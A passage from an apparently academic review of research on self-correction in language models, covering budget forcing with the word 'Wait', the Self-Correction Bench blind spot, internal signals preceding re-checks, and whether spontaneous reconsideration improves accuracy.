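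Comparing one long trace with several independent ones comes closer to separating the effect of re-checking from that of extra computation, because an independent attempt cannot re-check an earlier answer. Ghosal and colleagues divided about 16,000 tokens among separate attempts at each GSM8K problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose by about 10 points, whereas spending the same number of tokens on one forced trace lowered it by about 12. But 16,000 tokens is about forty times the length of the model's normal trace, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a single "Wait". *The Sequential Edge* reports the opposite result when each attempt explicitly builds on earlier ones. Across five open models and three sets of questions, this method beat independent attempts in 95.6 per cent of the configurations tested, with equal computation. Access to earlier work can therefore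 help, but the gain may not come from finding mistakes in that work.

Other researchers have found similar limits to forcing. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) develops an alternative on the grounds that longer induced reasoning can reduce accuracy and make models unstable. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) leaves budget forcing out of its comparison of ways to extend reasoning because the technique lowered the performance of reasoning models. That verdict is harsher than the GSM8K results support for a few insertions, but it is consistent with what happens after many. *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?* (Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, ICLR 2026) re-examines the technique with different model families, non-reasoning models and other keywords, and finds that it helps in some cases and not in others.

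### Forcing a model that has learned to stop early

Training can affect how much a model gains from being forced to keep reasoning. To save computation, developers usually limit the length of traces during reinforcement learning, and a trace that reaches the limit without an answer earns no reward. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, found that models trained this way use few tokens beyond the limit even when they are allowed many more.

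Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, was trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens. When later allowed about 64,000, the trained model used only 5,000 on average and solved 48 per cent of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The original model used 27,000 and solved 78 per cent.

If the trained model were only stopping too soon, forcing it to continue should recover some of the difference. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this by discarding its final answer and appending "Wait" up to four times. With the 64,000-token allowance, the forced model wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens per question. Its accuracy did not change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and by 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The researchers conclude that training both compressed the model's reasoning and taught it to stop early.

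Using 50% more tokens therefore did not improve AIME accuracy, even though the original model could solve many more of the problems. One published trace suggests that some of the extra tokens went to re-checking answers that were already correct. After finding the right answer, 25, the model goes over the calculation several times, writes that it is confident, and keeps 25. Such a re-check may be sound, but it cannot improve the score because the answer was already right.

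With a limit of only 4,096 tokens, the same intervention lowered accuracy by 36.1 points on AIME, 51.0 on GPQA Diamond and 5.1 on LiveCodeBench. The limit itself probably caused most of the fall, because an unfinished answer scores zero and forcing brought the average AIME trace to roughly 7,500 tokens. The unforced model had scored about 36 per cent on AIME at this limit, so forcing left almost no right answers, whereas even a re-check that spoiled many answers would have left some of them right. The losses also disappeared under the higher limit, when the model had room to finish. They would have remained if the re-checks had spoiled right answers on that scale.

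This is an inference from average scores, and it is less clear for LiveCodeBench, where the forced model still solved about a quarter of the problems within 4,096 tokens. But another of their experiments shows that a token limit can sharply lower a score. With about 4,100 tokens, the original model scored 4 per cent on GPQA Diamond because it rarely finished. When the software closed its trace and made it answer within the same total, it scored 60 per cent.

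The unchanged AIME score with the larger allowance is ambiguous, since the average would also stay the same if re-checking fixed as many answers as it spoiled. Experiments that control which errors are present before the re-check, as the Self-Correction Bench does by planting them, can count the fixes directly. Another approach is to force reconsideration at different levels of model uncertainty, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did, and see whether the benefit depends on the model's state.

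## What the word "Wait" contributes

The word "Wait" contains no information about raspberries or eggs, so any correction that follows has to come from the model. The word might prompt the model to use an ability to find errors that it already has, in which case the model still detects the error itself. It might also hint that there is an error, because people who write "wait" in the middle of a calculation have often just noticed a mistake. In that case, the word does part of the detecting.

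### The same mistake in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by presenting the same error in two places. The error appears either in the user's message, and the model replies to it, or in the model's own turn, as if the model had generated it, and the model continues from there.

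The simplest example is the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", followed by "The answer is 3." When the wrong answer was in the user's message, the model replied that it was wrong and that the answer was 2. When it was in the model's own turn, the model ended its turn without correcting it.

Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

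Each probability is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right answer despite the planted error. A blind spot of 0 means that the error's position makes no difference, and 1 means that the model corrects errors in the user's message but none in its own turn. If it corrects none in the user's message either, Tsui sets the value to 0. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, corrected 65.2 per cent of the errors in a set of arithmetic solutions when they came from the user and 1.9 per cent when they were in its own turn. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.97.

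The benchmark has three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions like the one above, 1,313 grade-school arithmetic problems with a mistake planted in the solution, and 448 problems with faulty solutions that language models produced themselves. Across these sets, 14 open non-reasoning models had an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

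Tsui then added "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn. The table shows the average percentage of problems the models got right.

| Condition | Trivial questions | Grade-school arithmetic | Real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| The same, plus "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| The same, plus "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| The same, plus "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
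| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

Appending "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, from 64.5 per cent to about 7. Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7 per cent over the three sets with thinking turned off. Appending "Wait" raised this to 86.8 per cent, slightly above the 84.3 per cent it scored with thinking turned on.

These results show that the models could correct most of the planted errors but usually didn't. They are weaker evidence of why "Wait" helps. "But" and "However" also worked, and all three words suggest that something is wrong with what came before. Tsui's comparison doesn't include a neutral word or a continuation with no added word, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from keeping the model from ending its turn, as it did after "The answer is 3."

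### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several training sets. In the ordinary sets, the median example contained none. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170.

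To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its blind spot fell by 76.0 per cent. Over 98 per cent of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, yet the model improved on mathematical problems, so it had probably learned a general habit of correction rather than more mathematics. The 76.0 per cent figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the training also lowered the model's correction rate for arithmetic errors in the user's message from 65.2 to 55.6 per cent, which shrinks the blind spot without any gain in self-correction. But self-correction did improve, as the model's correction rate for errors in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent.

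Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two models. For each error, the experiment recorded the model's internal state h at the last token of the error in both conditions and averaged the difference:

d = (1/N) Σ (h with the error in the model's turn − h with the error in the user's message)

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. Subtracting it pushes the model's state towards the one it would have if the user had made the error. In Llama, subtracting three times d raised the correction rate on the arithmetic problems from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent, while a push of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The position of an error in the conversation therefore affects whether the model corrects it.

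"Wait" must work almost entirely by some means other than making the model treat its own text as someone else's. Tsui measured how far the word moved the model's state along d. It moved Llama's by 0.09 times d and Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.01 times, far too little to explain the corrections. Tsui suspects that models learn in pretraining to associate such words with the re-evaluation that tends to follow them. That association could make the word a nudge, a hint, or both.

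### Planted errors and real ones

A model given the planted error 1 + 1 = 3 did not compute that answer itself, and would almost certainly have answered 2 if asked. Planted errors are therefore useful for showing that a model could have given the right answer, but the 64.5 per cent figure does not estimate how often models in normal use overlook mistakes they could have fixed.

For a more realistic test, Tsui collected wrong answers that three small models had given and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Tsui treats this range as a lower bound on the errors the models had the knowledge to catch. That bound is uncertain, because a model that sees a problem again may solve it on the second attempt without noticing what was wrong with the first. The samples are also small, and one estimate of 5.3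 per cent has a margin of error of 5.1 points.

The other 90 per cent or so may be errors that these models could not recognise in any position. So the unused ability is large for planted errors and apparently much smaller for real ones, at least in small models. This fits the modest gains from budget forcing, where the errors are always the model's own.

Another weakness of the trivial questions is that a model could get half of them (142 of 286) right without checking anything. These questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and the planted answer is always wrong, so a model that responded to "Wait" by switching to the other number would always be correct. Switching would not work on the arithmetic problems, which have many possible wrong answers, but solving the problem again from the beginning would.

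### A mathematical account of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a theory of both the blind spot and the effect of "Wait". They model an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state. They multiply the matrices ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁, which describe how each state depends on the one before, to get a single matrix for the whole passage. Its spectral radius ρ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If the matrix is applied repeatedly, disturbances die away when ρ is below 1 and can persist or grow otherwise. They argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

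They then give a threshold for correction words. Each word has a sensitivity κ, the relative size of the disturbance it causes, and it triggers self-correction only if

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

These two claims are inconsistent. Wherever the theory predicts a blind spot, ρ is at least 1, so the threshold is zero or negative and any word would pass it. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in that range. To explain the success of "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, where the word's sensitivity of 0.243 exceeds the threshold of 0.026. But at 0.95 their theory predicts no blind spot for the word to overcome.

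The theory also considers only the size of a disturbance, but in Tsui's experiment a random push as large as the effective one corrected no additional errors. Petrova and Vejsiu conclude that models need reinforcement learning to learn to correct themselves, yet Tsui removed most of the blind spot by training on examples. Petrova and Vejsiu's formal argument covers only error-free examples, not the kind Tsui used. The theory therefore gives little help in deciding what "Wait" does.

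### Re-checking before reasoning training

If "Wait" releases an existing ability, models with no training in reasoning should already have that ability. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a paper by researchers at the company Essential AI, tests for it in 40 copies of OLMo-2, an open model family, saved at different points in pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text collected mostly from the web. The researchers gave each copy faulty reasoning on six sets of tasks and appended "Wait,".

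In 231 of the 240 combinations of copy and task set, the model recovered from at least one error that the researchers had planted, and in 154 it recovered from at least one of its own. A single recovery is an easy standard to meet, but accuracy on the planted errors also rose with the amount of pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76. The test on the models' own errors was harder by design, because the researchers kept only questions that every copy of the same size had answered wrongly.

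In one example, the model had to find the input that would make a short program output two particular words. The program reversed the order of its input, but the model gave the words in their output order. After "Wait," it wrote that it thought its answer was wrong, and it swapped the two words. As with Tsui's two-number questions, switching to the obvious alternative would have given the same result.

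Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, prompted re-checking without using a trigger word. They compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model, with a version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces. On its own, the pretrained model re-examined its work in about 0.6 per cent of its answers to competition mathematics problems. When Zhu and colleagues had it continue the other model's reasoning from just before that model had written "wait", it produced a reflection in 18.6 per cent of cases.

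A pretrained model will sometimes start a re-check when the preceding text warrants one. It may also have been imitating the style of the borrowed reasoning, since text that sounds like a person thinking aloud makes "wait" more likely whether or not there is a mistake. The 18.6 per cent figure counts reflections, whether or not they led to a correction. Zhu and colleagues also found that the model's internal states differed before reflective and non-reflective continuations. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) identified internal features that make "wait" more or less likely.

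A model can have the ability to re-check its work without the habit of writing "wait". In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training histories of open models. The pretrained 7B version of OLMo-2 wrote it only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, so Essential AI's researchers were prompting re-checks with a word the model seldom wrote itself. In OLMo-3, its successor, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a later stage of training that included reasoning traces. Kou and colleagues also examined 18 models that began reinforcement learning without the word. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of them still almost never wrote "wait". Models evidently learn the word from their training data, and they can become much better at mathematics without it.

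### Switching on reasoning with "Okay"

A word unrelated to errors can also lead to re-checks. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. The model scored 21.3 per cent with thinking off and 71.6 per cent with thinking on. When they removed the special tokens that normally mark a reasoning trace and began the output with just "Okay", it scored 72.7 per cent. It also wrote "wait" about 40,000 times over the test, as often as in its normal thinking mode and about 90 times as often as with thinking off.

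The effect of "Okay" depends on training rather than on the word's meaning. The traces that Qwen3 learned from typically begin with "Okay". In a format that mixes cues for thinking and not thinking, the model scored 92.3 per cent on MATH500 when it began with "Okay" and 82.2 per cent when it began with "We", about the same as with thinking turned off. "We" did trigger thinking in another model, whose training traces begin with "We need".

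"Okay" doesn't suggest that anything is wrong, so a hint cannot explain the re-checks that followed it. The re-checks were also spontaneous, since the model generated each "wait" itself, although someone else supplied the "Okay" that started the trace. A single supplied word can therefore trigger a style of reasoning that includes checking. However, Qwen3-8B had already learned that style from reasoning traces, unlike most of the models in Tsui's main experiment.

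### Does "Wait" give the error away?

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) notes, drawing on linguistic research, that people use "wait" in conversation to mark reflection and correction as well as a literal pause. A model trained on human text should therefore assign a higher probability to a correction once the word has appeared. If so, appending "Wait" in effect tells the model that there is an error, which was always true in Tsui's experiments. Similarly, if a teacher said "check that one" only about wrong sums, a pupil who then found the mistake would have shown less ability than one who found it by looking over a page of mostly correct sums.

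Kou and colleagues provide figures from which one can estimate how strong the hint is. They gave OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions that were identical except that one contained an arithmetic error, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, it did so in 73.7 per cent of cases with an error and 25.4 per cent of cases without one. By Bayes' rule,

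odds of an error after "wait" = odds before × 0.737/0.254

Suppose one step in five is wrong, so the odds of an error are 1 to 4. A "wait" multiplies those odds by 2.9, raising the probability of an error from 20 to about 42 per cent. A model that continued from an inserted "Wait" as if it had generated the word itself might shift its expectations by a similar amount. On these numbers, the word is evidence of an error but far from decisive, since the step is still more likely to be right than wrong.

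The hint should be weaker still for models that learned from long reasoning traces, because they often write "wait" before confirming what they already have. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that "wait" is common in correct reasoning too, often when the model has already reached the solution and is double-checking it. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that eight reasoning models mostly confirmed their first answer when they reflected on it.

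An experiment by Essential AI's researchers shows what happens when the hint is spelled out. They compared faulty reasoning with no trigger, with "Wait,", and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with the plain "Wait," followed a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × A + (1 − e) × B

Here e is how often the model went on to acknowledge an error explicitly, A is its accuracy when the prompt states that there is a mistake, and B is its accuracy without a trigger and without acknowledging an error. "Wait," made little difference unless the model then acknowledged the error, in which case it did about as well as if the prompt had told it about the mistake.

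The benefit of the word therefore depends on e, which could be high for two reasons. The model may examine the reasoning and find the mistake, or it may have learned that an admission of error usually follows "Wait,". All the reasoning in the experiment was wrong, so an automatic admission would always have been correct.

As a control, researchers need to append "Wait" to correct answers too. If the word works mainly as a hint that the answer is wrong, models should report mistakes in correct work and often abandon right answers. If it triggers a real check, they should mostly recheck the work and keep their answers. Researchers should also append a neutral word to both correct and incorrect answers, to separate the effect of "Wait" from the effect of generating more text.

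Budget forcing is a rougher version of the control. Adding "Wait" did not lower s1's score on MATH500, where it had 465 right answers and 35 wrong ones. If s1 had treated "Wait" as reliable evidence of a mistake, it would have changed many of the right answers, and it could have offset that loss only by correcting some of the 35 wrong ones.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested a much stronger hint, which was false. They used a small reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained from Qwen, and chose 90 points in its traces where it already had the correct answer to a competition mathematics problem. At each point they inserted a statement that began with "Wait", admitted an error, and gave a specific wrong answer as the correct one. When they made the model answer immediately, it was right only 32.2 per cent of the time and repeated the inserted answer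 64.4 per cent of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent when they inserted nothing.

The hint changed most of the model's immediate answers, but when allowed to continue, the model nearly always rejected it. The false statement also supplied a conclusion, which the model adopted in only 5.0 per cent of cases. For this model at least, a suggestion of error does not determine the result of the re-check. The model might have recovered by comparing the suggestion with its earlier work or by solving the problem again, and the correct reasoning was still in the text.

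This makes the hint hypothesis unlikely as a full explanation of why "Wait" helps reasoning models. It could still explain the effect in the non-reasoning models in Tsui's experiment, which nobody tested on correct answers. These models learned mostly from text in which "Wait" is rare, and where it does occur it may be a stronger sign of a mistake. Even for them, a hint that an error exists does not locate or correct it. On the arithmetic problems, the models still had to do both themselves, and with "Wait" they succeeded about 80 per cent of the time.

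### An ability that needs a prompt

The every-time version of the self-initiation condition excludes any re-check that someone else starts, however well the model performs it, so an unused ability to re-check makes no difference. The evidence does make this version look arbitrary. A reasoning model may respond to a planted error by generating "Wait" and correcting the error, while a non-reasoning model corrects it only if a program adds the word. The every-time version counts the first correction as self-monitoring but not the second, even if the text from "Wait" onwards is identical.

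The capacity version requires the model to be able to start some of its own checks, which is a different ability from correcting an error once prompted. The models in Tsui's experiment had some of this ability, since they corrected 18.3 per cent of the arithmetic errors in their own turn without any prompt, although Llama-3.1-8B managed only 1.9 per cent. Whether that is enough depends on how reliable a capacity has to be. Successful fine-tuning does not show that a model had the capacity beforehand, just as being able to learn to swim in a week does not mean that someone can already swim. Psychologists face a similar question about children who use a strategy well when told to but do not think of using it themselves.

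The regulation version is the most favourable to prompted re-checking. "Wait" does not specify which step to examine or what to change, so whatever directs the re-check towards a particular mistake comes from the model and the text it has already produced. The model that Zhou and colleagues tested even reached a different conclusion from the one in the inserted text. It is still unclear whether the model uses information about its earlier reasoning to guide the re-check or just works through the problem again.

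An unused ability counts against a model on the responsive version. The model that let "The answer is 3" stand could have recognised the error, but this ability did not lead it to start a check. Appending "Wait" does not fix this, because the check then starts whether or not anything is wrong. Reasoning models do better. They have small or even negative blind spots, and phi-4-reasoning-plus began its continuation with "Wait" after 86.1 per cent of the planted errors in the trivial questions. To meet the responsive version, it would also have to write the word much less often after correct answers.

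## Re-checks that models start themselves

The debunking form of the argument depends on the premise that a model writes "Wait" whether or not anything has gone wrong. If that were true, a model would start its own re-checks automatically, rather than in response to a problem. Experiments can test the premise because it is about when and why the word appears.

### The "aha moment"

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with a simple rule that rewarded correct answers and no worked examples of reasoning. During training the model began to go back over its own solutions, and at one point it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment". *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that other groups who tried to reproduce this mostly saw self-reflection after similar training.

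Zichen Liu's group found self-reflection in models before reinforcement learning, so reward alone did not produce the re-checks. If it had, that would have been some evidence that they worked, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to right answers. In another replication, the model learned to correct itself without any exclamations signalling a re-check.

Kou and colleagues later traced "wait" to earlier training data in nearly every model they examined. The one exception was trained from a base model that wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, it wrote "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open a correction such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here". They suspect that even this base model already had a latent tendency to use the word.

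A habit learned from others can still be a response to something going wrong. For example, people learn to say "oops" from other people, but they say it when they have dropped something.

### Whether "wait" follows errors

Kou and colleagues' experiment with paired solutions is the most direct test of the debunking premise. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" following 73.7 per cent of planted errors and 25.4 per cent of correct steps, a difference of 48 percentage points. For budget forcing, the difference is zero. Question difficulty cannot explain OLMo-3's difference, because both solutions in a pair are for the same problem.

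Kou and colleagues also measured how this changed during training, using a standard statistic from research on perception:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often "wait" follows an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it follows a correct step. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so d′ is zero if the word appears equally often in both cases. During reinforcement learning, d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29 and the false-alarm rate rose from 19.9 to 25.4 per cent. The hit rate at the start must therefore have been about 47 per cent. Training made the word a better sign of an error, but also made the model more likely to write it after a correct step. One solution from the trained model contains "wait" 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

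The debunking premise is therefore false for this model, but the result covers only planted arithmetic errors. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to detect, because they are usually steps to which it assigned high probability when it wrote them.

False alarms also bear on the self-initiation condition. *Oops, Wait* sorts spontaneous uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after the probability of the answer jumps. Those before the jump tend to extend or reconsider the reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually", while those after it tend to verify or restate a conclusion, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". A re-check of the second kind may start without any sign of trouble, as when a pupil looks over every sum twice out of habit. If so, it would fail the responsive version of the condition.

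### What precedes the word inside the model

A model's internal state just before "wait" could contain a sign of trouble, or it could merely make the word likely. Troitskii and colleagues examined this state in an 8B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They broke it down into 32,768 features, each of which is active in some contexts and inactive in others. For each feature they estimated how much the probability of "wait" depended on it:

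contribution of a feature = P("wait") − P("wait" with the feature set to zero)

They then studied the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. The features that promoted "wait" were mostly active where the model was backtracking or verifying something. Those that suppressed it were active in more varied situations, such as when the model was starting over or wrapping up. One responded to the full stop at the end of a stretch of reasoning.

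They also added single features to the model's state at the start of its answers to 100 competition mathematics problems. The model solved 81 without this intervention and between 79 and 84 with each of three suppressing features. With a promoting feature, it solved only 61 and wrote traces that were typically 45 per cent longer. The feature could have wasted effort in this way by acting as a false alarm or merely by making the text more hesitant.

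Troitskii and colleagues chose the features for their effect on the word "wait", using traces cut off just before the model wrote it. They did not compare correct steps with incorrect ones, so the experiment shows that the features predict "wait" and help cause it, but does not show that any of them tracks problems in the reasoning.

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, followed the build-up to "Wait" through the layers of two small reasoning models. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and applying its output step to an intermediate layer shows which words it would favour if the computation ended there. One of the models has 28 layers, and Du and colleagues examined 535 places where it was about to write "Wait":

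- In layers 8 to 15, they found a direction in the model's state that corresponds to how much reasoning to do. At one end it favours words like "detailed" and at the other words like "concise".
- In layers 16 to 21, words that mark a turn, such as "but" and "however", compete with words that sum up, such as "so" and "therefore".
- From layer 22 onwards, "Wait" becomes steadily more probable until the software is likely to sample it.

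When Du and colleagues pushed the early layers towards "detailed", the middle layers favoured "but" over "so", and "Wait" became more likely at the end. Adding "Be detailed" to the prompt had the same effect, and "Be concise" had the opposite one. They describe the sequence as latent monitoring that leads to overt self-reflection.

The signal that Du and colleagues found in the early layers seems more like control than monitoring. It sets how long the model reasons, and a user can change it with two words in the prompt, so some of the control seems to come from the user even when the model writes "Wait" itself. Du and colleagues did not compare right and wrong steps, so their results don't connect the signal to mistakes.

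### A signal that things are going badly

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a sign of success or failure without reference to "wait". They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They fed these conversations to Qwen3-8B and took the first paragraph written after the assistant had worked out the rule. Within that paragraph, they compared the model's internal state before and after the point where the text satisfied the rule:

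v = average state after the rule is satisfied − average state before

The direction v should point from not yet succeeding towards succeeding. It generalised well to rules that Jiang and colleagues did not use to construct it.

Jiang and colleagues then had Qwen3-8B solve 455 AIME problems and tracked its state along v. The signal dropped sharply just before the model wrote phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually". It was also lower on average in traces that contained such phrases than in traces of similar length without them. When the researchers pushed the state down along v, more traces contained backtracking, and when they pushed it up, fewer did. In a separate test on 225 programming problems, the signal tended to be higher for correct code than for the same code with bugs.

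A signal inside the model reflects how the work seems to be going, and changing that signal changes how often the model re-checks. This is the best evidence so far that spontaneous re-checks can meet the responsive version of the condition.

The signal follows the model's confidence, though, which can be misplaced, so it does not reliably detect errors. When Jiang and colleagues shortened the variable names in a program to single letters, the signal fell more consistently than it did for logical bugs, although the program still worked. They also trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". Using that word in their code made these copies explain the code less, as if they had become more confident in the solution.

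Such mistakes do not turn monitoring into a blanket policy, any more than they did for the overconfident learners in Nelson and Leonesio's experiment.

### Knowing when to stop

Checking also involves stopping, and reasoning models often stop late. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) recorded where the right answer first appeared in traces from three models. In over half of the correct responses, the model continued past that point. One trace reached the answer after 500 tokens and continued for another 452.

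They argue that the models nevertheless have the information they would need to stop on time. To bring it out, they used software that keeps several partial traces going at once. At each step it retains those with the highest average log-probability:

Φ = (1/k) × Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens)

Here k is the number of tokens so far, and the sum runs over all k tokens. A high Φ means the model assigned the whole trace a high probability. On 100 competition mathematics problems, a 7B model scored 84 per cent with ordinary sampling and used 3,419 tokens on average. When the software kept four traces going, the model scored 92 per cent and used 2,609 tokens. In searches that kept more traces, the end-of-thinking marker was usually the model's top-ranked token as soon as it became a candidate on one of the retained traces.

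The model's probabilities therefore contain information about which traces are good and when they are complete. But a model writing a single trace cannot compare it with the alternatives, so the search software makes the comparison. In ordinary use, this information does not reliably make the model stop when a trace is complete. It also may not be an assessment of correctness. Conventional, tidy solutions are more probable than rambling ones and could also be right more often, so probability could correlate with correctness without any such assessment.

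### Re-checking without "wait"

If many spontaneous re-checks are unnecessary, removing the words that introduce them should do little harm. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. Their method, NoWait, lowers the probability of 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "again", so far that the model almost never produces them. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after suppression on three sets of competition problems.

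| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |

The traces became 13 to 31 per cent shorter, and accuracy hardly changed on the harder problems. Differences of two or three points mean little on a test as small as AIME.

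This fits the idea that many uses of "wait" are idle, but the models kept checking when the words were suppressed. In one such trace, Qwen3-32B still noticed and discarded a false solution to an equation, then verified its answer in both original equations. With the words allowed, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times. A re-check therefore does not need the word "wait", which weakens premise 4 of the debunking form, because that premise relies partly on the shared wording of spontaneous and triggered re-checks.

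Suppression did more harm to other models. The smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned from the outputs of larger ones, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to this training, though the models are also smaller than Qwen3-32B. One image-reasoning model's score on a difficult test fell from 34.8 to 27.5 per cent, while its answers became 60 per cent shorter. The list of suppressed words also includes ordinary ones such as "other" and "any", so some of the harm may be unrelated to re-checking.

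Some models do extra reasoning without writing any words. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions and read off its preferred answer after each of 30 passes. It first settled on "fish" when asked what starfish are classified as, and later switched to "echinoderm".

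Huginn reversed itself in this way in 32 per cent of cases, and its accuracy was 34 per cent higher in those cases than in the others. The answer it abandoned was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Huginn took 54 per cent more steps to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

These reversals cannot come from imitating people who write "wait", because the model writes nothing while it reasons. Cui and Ye conclude that it can be wrong, notice and recover, but they do not establish that it notices. An early answer based on loose association could give way to a better one as the computation continues, without the model detecting that the first was wrong. Only 52 per cent of reversals ended on the right answer. The breakdown of abandoned answers covers only wrong options, so it is also unclear whether the model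 ever abandoned a right one. The researchers also fixed the number of passes in advance, so Huginn does not decide to take another look.

### Spontaneous shifts and accuracy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined spontaneous and triggered reconsideration on the same problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning and saved copies of it at 20 points in the training. Each copy attempted the 500 MATH-500 problems, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the solver slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. It made eight attempts at each of four sampling temperatures, which control how randomly the software picks tokens. That comes to 320,000 attempts at the mathematics problems alone. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics.

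They looked for what they call reasoning shifts. A trace contained a shift if the model wrote an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "hold on", and then materially revised its plan. They used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether a trace met this standard. A re-check that only confirmed the answer did not count.

Across all models and tasks, about 6 per cent of traces contained a shift. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.6 per cent of traces with a shift were right, compared with 16.4 per cent of traces without one. The stricter label of an "Aha!" moment applied only when the model had consistently failed a problem at earlier training stages, with few shifts, and traces with a shift now did better than average on it. These moments were rarer still, occurring in 92 of 16,000 combinations of problem and training stage in mathematics at the highest temperature.

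The pooled accuracy figures exaggerate the contrast. Rush Hour accounts for about 83 per cent of the small model's shifts, and the model solved almost none of those puzzles whether it shifted or not. In mathematics, 2.6 per cent of its traces contained a shift, and those traces were right 14.4 per cent of the time, compared with 32.7 per cent for the rest. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 8. In crosswords, accuracy was higher with shifts in one analysis and lower in another, but neither difference was statistically significant once they controlled for the problem.

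They conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning, not a mechanism for self-correction. But shifts would also be more common in faulty reasoning if the model made them in response to trouble. People who go to the doctor are less healthy on average than people who stay at home, partly because feeling ill is what sends them. Grouping the mathematics traces by outcome shows that about 3.3 per cent of wrong traces contained a shift, compared with 1.2 per cent of right ones. Even so, nearly 97 per cent of wrong traces contained no shift.

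Hard problems could produce this pattern by causing both errors and shifts, even if the model detects no errors. At a temperature of zero, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 20 per cent of traces with a shift and 65 per cent of those without one. When the researchers made the model try again, the corresponding figures were 26 and 67 per cent. The gap narrowed only from 45 to 41 percentage points, so the problems themselves, rather than the shifts, probably explain much of it.

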